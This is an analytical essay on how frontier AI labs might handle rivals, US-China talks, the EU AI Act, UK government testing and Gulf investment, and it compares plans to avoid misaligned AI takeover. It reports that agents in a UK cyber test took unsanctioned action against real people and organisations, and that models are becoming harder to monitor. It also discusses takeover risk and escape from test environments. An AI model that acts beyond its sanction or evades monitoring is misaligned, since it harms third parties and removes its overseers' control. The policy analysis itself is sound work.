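In July, China launched its own body for AI cooperation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promised to share AI with the developing world. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests before his September summit with Trump in Washington. The US could therefore offer to loosen the controls in exchange for an agreement that both countries slow down, but it would give up some of the protection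 that lets it slow down without China.

The two governments have agreed on much less than a slowdown:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Week of September 21 | Notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security | US proposal |
| September 25–26 | A channel for handling AI incidents, with more talks in November | Announced by both governments |
| September 25–26 | Faster work on military crisis communications | Announced by both governments |
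| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| None | A slower pace of AI development | Rejected by Trump and Chinese state media |

The proposal on notification came when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI. The summit followed a few days later. It produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI.

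At the summit Xi said that AI should always stay "under human control". Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by ABC News, thought both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but their interest in competing made aggressive joint action very difficult.

Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen. Describing the result on CNBC on November 20, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Both versions concern how armies use AI and don't limit how fast labs develop it. Bessent said this too, and added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

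The incident channel is more relevant to labs. If a swarm of American agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through the channel could keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel could also give each government evidence about the danger. That evidence might lead each side to see losing control as worse, which makes a pause more attractive in the two-state model.

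### What could each side check?

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China on four levels of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the hardest is a full pause. At the UN Security Council on September 23, he suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then developing ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then building a global alert system.

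A biological weapons ban comes first mainly because both countries would lose from a pandemic. Such a ban is hard to verify. The 1972 treaty against these weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. But a state can do its part without trusting anyone, by making its own labs' models refuse to help with such weapons.

A speed limit on AI development is much harder. Amodei compares it to the SALT talks, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The newspaper points to the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground because other countries couldn't reliably detect them there.

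By that logic, the first limits should apply to large things that are hard to hide. A state can estimate the size of its rival's biggest data centres from satellite images and the centres' power supply. It can track much of the world's chip production because few companies can make advanced chips. The new American rule on remote access would help in third countries, since suppliers have to find out who is renting the chips they sell. But to learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need to get inside, or each side would need tamper-proof equipment that reported the size of training runs without revealing the model.

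Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the US and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research. They put verification at its centre because the countries don't trust each other. The limit on training would be easier to check than the research ban, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, while research can take place in a small office. But better training methods would gradually weaken a limit on chips, as they would under an agreement between labs, so it would probably provide only a temporary delay.

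IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. IFP also wants a longer American lead, to gain time and bargaining power, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Noahpinion's summary of its report. Work on verification is worth starting before either government wants a deal, because equipment that inspectors can trust may take years to develop and a frightened government may want it within weeks.

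### What can a lab do about China?

The China argument applies mainly to a slowdown by all the leading American labs together. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and OpenAI doesn't, the American lead over China hardly changes, because the two companies' best public models are roughly level. Anthropic may fall behind OpenAI, which is a good commercial reason to worry but not a national security one. A lab that cites China as a reason not to slow down on its own should explain how its delay would help China.

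OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come close to accepting this. He told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. In September he wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness.

A lab can lobby for the export controls it wants, but the results are uncertain. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee on December 2, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that could let China close the gap. A week later, Trump moved to allow sales of the H200 chip to China. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked the government to stop Chinese labs from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department did so in November. Anthropic can't take much credit, since the House had already passed a bill on remote access in January,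 by 369 votes to 22.

A lab can also choose its customers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from China from using its services, wherever they are based, and Chhabra said no other frontier lab had done so. Combined with better security and measures against distillation, this restriction protects a lead without any new law, but it loses the lab some sales.

Publishing safety research helps even if China never slows down. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the US told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A lab that finds a better way to detect hidden misalignment has the same reason to share it with Chinese labs, though it would have to check that the method doesn't also make models much more capable.

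Labs can also talk to Chinese researchers, which Anthropic says it supports. How their leaders talk about China may affect those conversations. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger, and that it would be better to stress what both countries could lose. Amodei might answer that he can't argue for chip controls without explaining why he fears China. But a lab can make that case to Congress and still offer Chinese researchers something they would want, such as early warning of a dangerous fault in a training method both sides use.

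A lab can say in advance how it would use a larger lead over China, even though it can't negotiate a treaty, inspect a Chinese data centre or decide which chips Nvidia may sell. Anthropic wants the US to be 12 to 24 months ahead, partly so that labs have time to be careful. If chip controls produce such a lead, outsiders will want to know how many of those months Anthropic would spend on safety, and its answer would be more convincing if it named a number before the lead existed.

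## What can other governments require of a US lab?

Unlike the US, the European Union has a law written for frontier models. Under its AI Act, officials in Brussels can demand a lab's documents, test its model and order the model off the European market. Britain has no such law and relies on labs to share their models voluntarily. Gulf states gain influence by supplying labs with money and sites for data centres.

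### What the AI Act demands

The EU AI Act applies to American labs because it covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the think tank CEPS (2026) points out. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have much heavier duties. The Act's *Article 55* defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the European market, for instance by threatening public health or security. The law presumes that a model has such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

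The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. A lab must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, once it knows it is developing one of these models.

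In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postponed many of the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It left the rules for frontier models alone:

| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 |
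| The Commission's power to enforce both | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Rules for many high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |

The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a lab with $65 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is nearly $2 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also require access to a model for testing and order a lab to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks fail.

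Labs can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta hasn't signed. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

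The Act is weakest on models that a lab uses only internally. Its duties depend on a model being on the European market, and its preamble excludes purely internal use that isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. No court has decided whether a model used only for automated AI research falls outside the law. A lab could argue that it does. The Commission could answer that the Act mentions risks from a model's "development", and that an escaped agent can affect Europeans before anyone sells it.

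### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A lab can be fined for giving misleading answers, and the office can test the model itself if the answers aren't enough.

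*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The labs have to answer these questions, and they didn't choose the regulator, unlike the embedded evaluators, whom they choose themselves.

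It is less certain that the Commission can check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. One of the groups, Pour Demain, estimates that by 2030 the EU AI Office will need at least 160 staff to supervise these models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

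The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A $2 billion fine for a frontier lab would presumably provoke a stronger reaction. The threat may make the Commission slower to punish labs, though it can still ask questions and demand changes.

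### When a European rule applies everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies' own choices. A company that can't cheaply make one product for Europe and another for everyone else follows the stricter rule everywhere.

Some European rules affect how a lab handles a frontier model everywhere. If a lab secures a model's weights to meet a European rule, it also protects the model it sells elsewhere, because the weights are the same. A test for dangerous abilities has to be run only once, and the lab will know the result when it sells the model in the US. By contrast, a lab can easily show a notice only to European users, or release a model in the US first if European paperwork takes another month. So rules about how a lab builds and secures a model tend to spread beyond Europe, while rules that only take time to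 meet tend to delay the European release.

A lab will withhold a model if obeying the rule would hurt it more than leaving the market. Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $65 billion, and 20% of it, or $13 billion, comes from Europe. Even the maximum fine would take only 15% of that European revenue, so the lab would probably stay. But if the Commission insisted on changes that delayed the model worldwide by six months, the lab might well leave Europe to protect its lead.

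So far labs have rarely withheld models, and seldom because of safety law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act against these models, so they can't show how labs will react to a serious order.

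### Britain's voluntary model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, often before their release. It can't fine a lab or block a model. Until this summer, these agreements gave the UK better access to models than the European Commission had under EU law. By May, AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting hands-on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

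Labs cooperate with government testers partly because they learn from the work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that working with the two governments improved its safeguards against biological misuse. Labs may also prefer voluntary testing to a law. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that he would consider binding rules if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

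The institute's test of two OpenAI models, published on December 1, shows what such a tester can add. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest just over five hours.

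The models succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence about this one network. If their true success rate were below 78%, they would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But no defenders were watching the network, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error started them further inside than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The institute, however, thinks the models can do more than it measured, and called its result "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

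Based on the result, the centre told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take old systems offline if they can't protect them. The institute also thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. That forecast gives defenders a rough deadline, which they would not have had if a lab had tested the model privately. But the findings came out at least two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, which was too late for anyone to use them to argue against the release, though the public could still use them to prepare.

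Testing by foreign governments also carries risks. AISI disclosed this year that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It traced the behaviour to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and has tightened its security, though it says there is more to do. A lab that gives testers a model without safeguards needs to know how well they can contain it.

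British access also depends on the US government. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1, which it launched on September 1. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. By October 12 the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan was confident this would continue but said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

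Britain plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to require organisations to report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government hasn't yet decided which companies would have to report.

### What the June order taught America's allies

When the US order of June 12 led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied governments learned that they had no say. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Bracy quotes both men in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

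The order strengthened an existing movement. Earlier that month, the Commission had proposed a package to build up European chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, and Canada had just published a strategy that promised its people a choice of AI tools. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that more governments were trying to build their own AI, but that the most advanced models and most large-scale computing power remained in a few countries.

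It is harder to show that customers left. Bracy mentions dozens of European governments, companies and organisations that were moving away from big American technology firms or planning to, but their concerns went beyond one AI model. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and customers who could fall back on one of Anthropic's older models lost little. Customers fear a longer order that covers every model.

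Open-weight models are the obvious insurance against losing access, since nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. They are also getting closer to the frontier. In July the institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to keep dangerous abilities away from foreigners may push some foreigners towards models that neither the US government nor an American lab can supervise.

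The order also weakens Europe's bargaining position with the labs. A regulator that has just complained about losing Fable 5 will find it awkward to recall the next model. GovAI's report suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access to models than European regulation.

### Money and data centres in the Gulf

Gulf states have no law like the AI Act, but they have cheap energy and a lot of capital. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic.

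The host states gain an industry that doesn't depend on oil, access to chips they couldn't otherwise buy, and a reason for the US to care about their safety. The labs gain computing power sooner than they could build it at home. The US keeps some control because the chips need export licences. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting rules.

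A host government can tax a data centre, cut its power, or demand something in return for leaving it alone. How much this matters depends on what the lab runs there. If a site in one Gulf state holds 15% of a lab's computing power and the lab uses it only to answer customers' questions, losing the site would mean slower service and some lost sales. If the lab is training its next model there, losing the site could shorten its lead over other labs by months.

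Security is the bigger worry, because a state that controls the building, the guards and the visas has a far better chance of reaching the weights than a hacker abroad, and it might share what it learns with China. American officials had pressed the Emirati company G42 to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. War is also a danger. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

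Investors have less direct power. A fund with a 3% stake and no board seat can't order a lab to do anything, but if the lab expects that fund to supply a quarter of its next round, its leaders will be reluctant to offend the fund's owners. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Amodei wrote that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators and could give them some soft power over Anthropic, but that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wanted investment with no conditions beyond financial ones. He still opposed putting large training clusters in the region, because authoritarian governments could use control of AI's supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

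That is a sensible limit, though a lab short of chips will be tempted to relax it. A lab can reduce the danger by keeping its newest weights and its training runs in the US and using Gulf sites to serve older models, whose theft would do less harm. It can also raise money from enough investors that it could refuse any one of them. Both precautions are easier to take before the lab needs another data centre.

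## How can a lab turn this into one plan?

A lab's decisions about rivals, governments and foreign states affect one another. A delay gains little if a foreign intelligence service steals the model in the meantime, and a lab that takes Gulf money to keep up with its rivals will find it harder to keep its newest model weights out of the Gulf. Researchers have published several plans that try to address these decisions together. The plans differ mainly in how much help a lab can expect and when it should slow down.

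### Who is willing to help?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025):

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in close cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
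| D | A small team inside a company | Little time, and few chips |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Greenblatt guesses that the risk of misaligned AI taking over is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where a company's leaders and staff matter most. Under Plan E, the priority is to create some political will.

In early December 2026, the leading labs are between Plans C and D. Their endorsement of a slower pace and Anthropic's six-week delay go further than Plan D assumes. But Plan C needs a leader that can use up at least two months of its lead, and no lab clearly has a lead that long.

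### Plans for one company

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a plan for a fictional developer called Magma in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). Magma's goal is to reduce the extreme risks from everyone's AI, including its own. It improves its models as fast as it can until they start to speed up AI research substantially. Until then, it spends most of its safety effort warning others about the danger, preparing to use AI for safety research, and building very strong security.

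Magma's story can end in three ways: it develops AI that it trusts enough to replace its own researchers, it joins a long coordinated pause, or it gives up its place at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction. Clymer doesn't count on much early help from governments, and expects some rivals to be less careful than Magma and foreign states to try to steal its work.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a lab in the Plan C situation. They assume that a responsible lab is 1 to 12 months ahead, and that its leaders would slow down for several months if they had to but would lean towards going ahead. The plan has four phases:

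1. The lab prepares, until AI roughly triples the research work its staff can do.
2. It adds safeguards and gets as much useful safety work out of its models as it can.
3. When the models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, it stops improving their general abilities and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. It hands over to the models, which then build their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

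Greenblatt and Larsen want the pause to come late because more capable models can do more safety work per month. They accept some risk of losing control before then. They also expect real companies to do worse, by improving their models too fast and letting AI take over gradually without ever deciding that it should. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a lab follows the plan.

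A lab's main choice is whether to slow down early or late. A late pause makes sense if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up rivals, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms already far above the safety line prefer to keep racing. A lab with no interest in safety would also announce a plan to race now and be careful later. A short delay now at least shows whether the lab can withstand one, and gives it practice at moving people and chips to safety work.

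Poor security can change the timing. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that if China advances mostly on what leaks from American labs, those labs might agree to go only as fast as China would have gone without the leaks.

A lab can also stop, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research for the eventual leader to use. The sacrifice would show governments that the lab was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that careless rivals might ignore the research, but warn that this is a convenient thing for a lab to believe. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this plan.

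### A plan that begins with governments

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which sets out a more ambitious plan, also called Plan A. Larsen and Greenblatt are among its six authors. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, to 2040.

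In Plan A, the two countries make a deal in 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that neither side has to trust the other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move those chips into data centres that both sides inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Training stops during the first year, then resumes under common limits, with almost all research open to everyone. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, the two sides pause again and use that AI to work on alignment.

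The plan also penalises breaking the deal. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), each country builds new data centres where the other could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side destroys its own chips so the other can't take them.

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. He points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade, so the two sides can't wait forever.

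Plan A requires a great deal from governments but very little judgement from labs. Labs would still train and sell models, but they would publish nearly all their research and wait for the common limit to rise, so no lab would have much of a lead to use.

Plan A drew several kinds of criticism, and Mowshowitz collects and answers many of the objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Many critics said that America or China would never agree. One argued that China might accept equality but not a deal that kept America ahead, while another thought America would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until both sides had enough to gain. That's true, but a lab can't use it to predict when an agreement will happen.

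Ramez Naam called the controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism", however well intended. Mowshowitz thinks that comparison is unfair because the plan is designed to limit abuse, and argues that anyone who accepts the danger has to accept some restrictions. Much of the dispute depends on whether superintelligence is near, which Naam doubts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the danger but doubts that the plan would work as written, because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that trying the plan would convince leaders to shut down AI development instead.

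One reader of the announcement of *AI 2040* worried that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous, and another pointed out that labs can't take back published research. A lab therefore shouldn't start publishing everything on its own in the hope that a deal will follow.

Hamamoto reports that the authors give their own plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening, against 25 to 50% for a race at nearly full speed. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the US attempted the plan starting in 2029. He estimates 40% if the leading lab instead spends some of its lead on safety, and 25% for the race.

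The authors have also changed their minds about where to begin. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he possibly regretted having nothing important happen before the deal with China, since serious rules at home might make a deal easier to get. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Hamamoto lists one that a lab could adopt immediately, which is to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the older models could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest ones can, and few labs would accept that limit unless others did too.

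### One decision, worked through

None of these plans tells a lab whether to delay its next model by a few months. Suppose a lab and one rival are both close to building an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and only the one that arrives first matters. If the lab goes straight ahead, it has a 70% chance of arriving first and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. If it delays, its chance of arriving first falls to 50% and its risk falls to 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

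If the rival's risk is 15%, the total risk without a delay is

0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 15% = 11.5%,

and with a delay it is

0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 15% = 10%.

The delay makes the world safer, even though the more dangerous developer now wins more often. But the answer changes if the rival is worse:

| Rival's risk | Total if the lab goes ahead | Total if the lab delays | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
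| 15% | 11.5% | 10% | Delay |
| 22.5% | 13.75% | 13.75% | Neither |
| 25% | 14.5% | 15% | Go ahead |

The lab's own numbers are the same in every row, so its choice depends entirely on what it thinks of its rival.

The break-even point of 22.5% depends on the lab's lead and on how well it would use the time. With a bigger lead, the delay might cut the lab's chance of arriving first only to 60%. The break-even would then rise to 40%, and going ahead would be justified only if the lab put its rival's risk above that. If the lab used the delay badly and its own risk fell only to 8%, the break-even would drop to 15%. A lab therefore has a weak case for a three-month delay if it can't say how it would use the time.

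A lab that is unsure how risky its rival is can average its estimates, weighting each by how likely it is. If it thinks the rival's risk is either 15% or 25%, it should go ahead only if it is more than 75% sure of the higher figure. At even odds the average is 20%, and delaying is still slightly safer.

Both options look poor next to a joint delay. If both labs delay, the first lab keeps its 70% chance of arriving first. If the rival's risk then falls to 8%, the total is

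0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 8% = 5.9%.

This matters even to a lab that thinks its rival is reckless. Suppose the rival's risk is 25%, and would fall to 12.5% if it delayed too. The total risk would be 14.5% if the first lab went ahead, 15% if it delayed alone, and 7.25% if both delayed. A delay is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 7% chance that the rival will follow. A lab should ask its rival whether it would follow before deciding that a delay is pointless.

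The example treats all catastrophes as equal, ignores who would hold power after a success, and allows only one rival. Its percentages are also far more precise than anyone's knowledge, since a lab can't reliably tell a rival at 20% from one at 25%. *AI 2040* gives estimates of the risk of takeover when a leading lab spends some of its lead, and they range from about 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Larsen and Kokotajlo), even though the three had worked on these questions together for months.

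### Who should judge the rival?

The answer depends on how dangerous the lab thinks its rival is, which is the estimate it has the least evidence for and the strongest reason to distort. A lab can test its own models and read its own incident reports, but it knows its rival mostly from released models, gossip and former employees. If it decides that the rival is dangerous, it can keep its revenue and its lead, and continue to think well of itself. This bias can happen without anyone lying, since people who join a lab because they think it is more careful than the others will readily accept a high estimate of the others' risk.

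The rival can reason the same way. Suppose two labs each think their own risk is 10% and the other's is 25%, when each lab's true risk is 15%. Both go ahead, and the total risk is 15%. If both had delayed and halved their risk, it would have been 7.5%.

A lab can at least make its judgement harder to bias. Before it knows whether its next model will be ahead, it should write down how much risk it thinks each rival poses and why. It should assess itself in the same way, and show both assessments to people who own no shares in the company. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust already have to approve the company's reasoning when that reasoning relies heavily on what rivals do. A lab could apply a similar rule to any decision not to delay, since it can easily carry on as planned without noticing that it has made a decision.

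An evaluator that works inside several labs, as METR briefly did in early 2026, could compare them on the same scale. It couldn't reveal one lab's secrets to another, but it could tell a lab that it seemed to be greatly overestimating a rival. Labs could also publish how far they have automated their own research, as IFP recommends in the report that Noahpinion summarised, which would leave their rivals less to guess.

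Government testing could also help, even without a veto. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI because the centre couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. This seriously weakens the tests as a safeguard, but if the centre shared its findings about every lab's models, each lab would know more about the risk it cites to justify its own speed.

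When the estimate is close to the break-even point, a lab should delay, because self-interest probably biases the estimate upward. If the lab puts its rival at 25% and suspects that this bias has inflated the figure by a quarter, the corrected figure is 20%, which makes delay the safer choice.

### Situations, actions and warning signs

A real plan has to cover more than one rival and one delay. The table below starts from the four things that change a lab's options most:

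| Situation | Sensible action | Sign that the plan should change |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead:** several months | Delay the next training run and give its chips to safety work | A rival's internal models are closer than expected |
| **Lead:** days or weeks | Keep delays short and offer rivals a joint one | A rival accepts, or delays first |
| **Lead:** none, and no way back to the front | Stop racing and do safety research that others can use | The leaders ignore the research |
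| **Rivals:** careful, and evaluators confirm it | Match their safeguards and propose a common limit | Evaluators report a breach |
| **Rivals:** careless | Keep all checks on the lab's own models and press for rules | Outside estimates of the rivals' risk move past the break-even point |
| **Government:** willing to enforce limits | Ask for common tests and legal cover for a joint limit | Officials attach political conditions |
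| **Government:** hostile to limits | Slow down alone where possible, and keep cash and a second supplier | A serious incident changes officials' minds |
| **Weights:** a foreign state could steal them | Fix security before training a much more capable model | Signs of theft, after which the lab should assume its lead is gone |

When the rows conflict, security should usually come first, because a lab can't plan a long pause around a lead that a foreign state could steal.

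The government's stance could also change faster than a lab can adapt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. A government project might therefore take so many chips that no company outside it could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether the courts would allow this. A lab should know which safety work it would continue if it had only a tenth of its current chips.

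Warning signs help only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested in response to *AI 2040* that people who disagree about AI could agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because the field has already rushed past several of what people used to call red lines.

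When Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it was still working out what should follow. A lab could avoid this by attaching a default action to each trigger. For instance, if its agents escape a test environment, training would stop until an outside evaluator has read the incident report, unless the board publishes its reasons for continuing. An outsider should also be able to announce that a trigger has occurred, because the lab's executives will always be able to find some ambiguity about whether it has.

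Some steps are worthwhile in nearly every row of the table. In the worked example, if the lab cut its own risk from 10% to 8% without losing any time, the total would fall by 1.4 percentage points whatever the rival's risk was. Better monitoring of its own agents and letting staff speak freely to evaluators are steps of this kind. Backups, tested fallback models and protection against theft take more money and time, but they are also worthwhile in nearly every row. *What AI companies should do* argues that some expensive steps are worth taking alone because they make so much difference to safety.

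Greenblatt and Larsen add that a lab can use its AI to give everyone more time. Its models could design the inspection equipment that a joint slowdown would need, and the lab loses little if no agreement is reached. They also list weapons research as a way to extend a lead, though they acknowledge that it is dangerous. It doesn't belong among the steps that help in nearly all cases, because it could frighten a rival state into racing or attacking.

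### Should a private company be making these choices?

Many people will object to the whole exercise. If a company's decision can change the risk of a worldwide catastrophe by several percentage points, its executives have no right to make it based on their opinion of a competitor. Nobody elected them, and the people who would bear most of the risk have no say in the decision.

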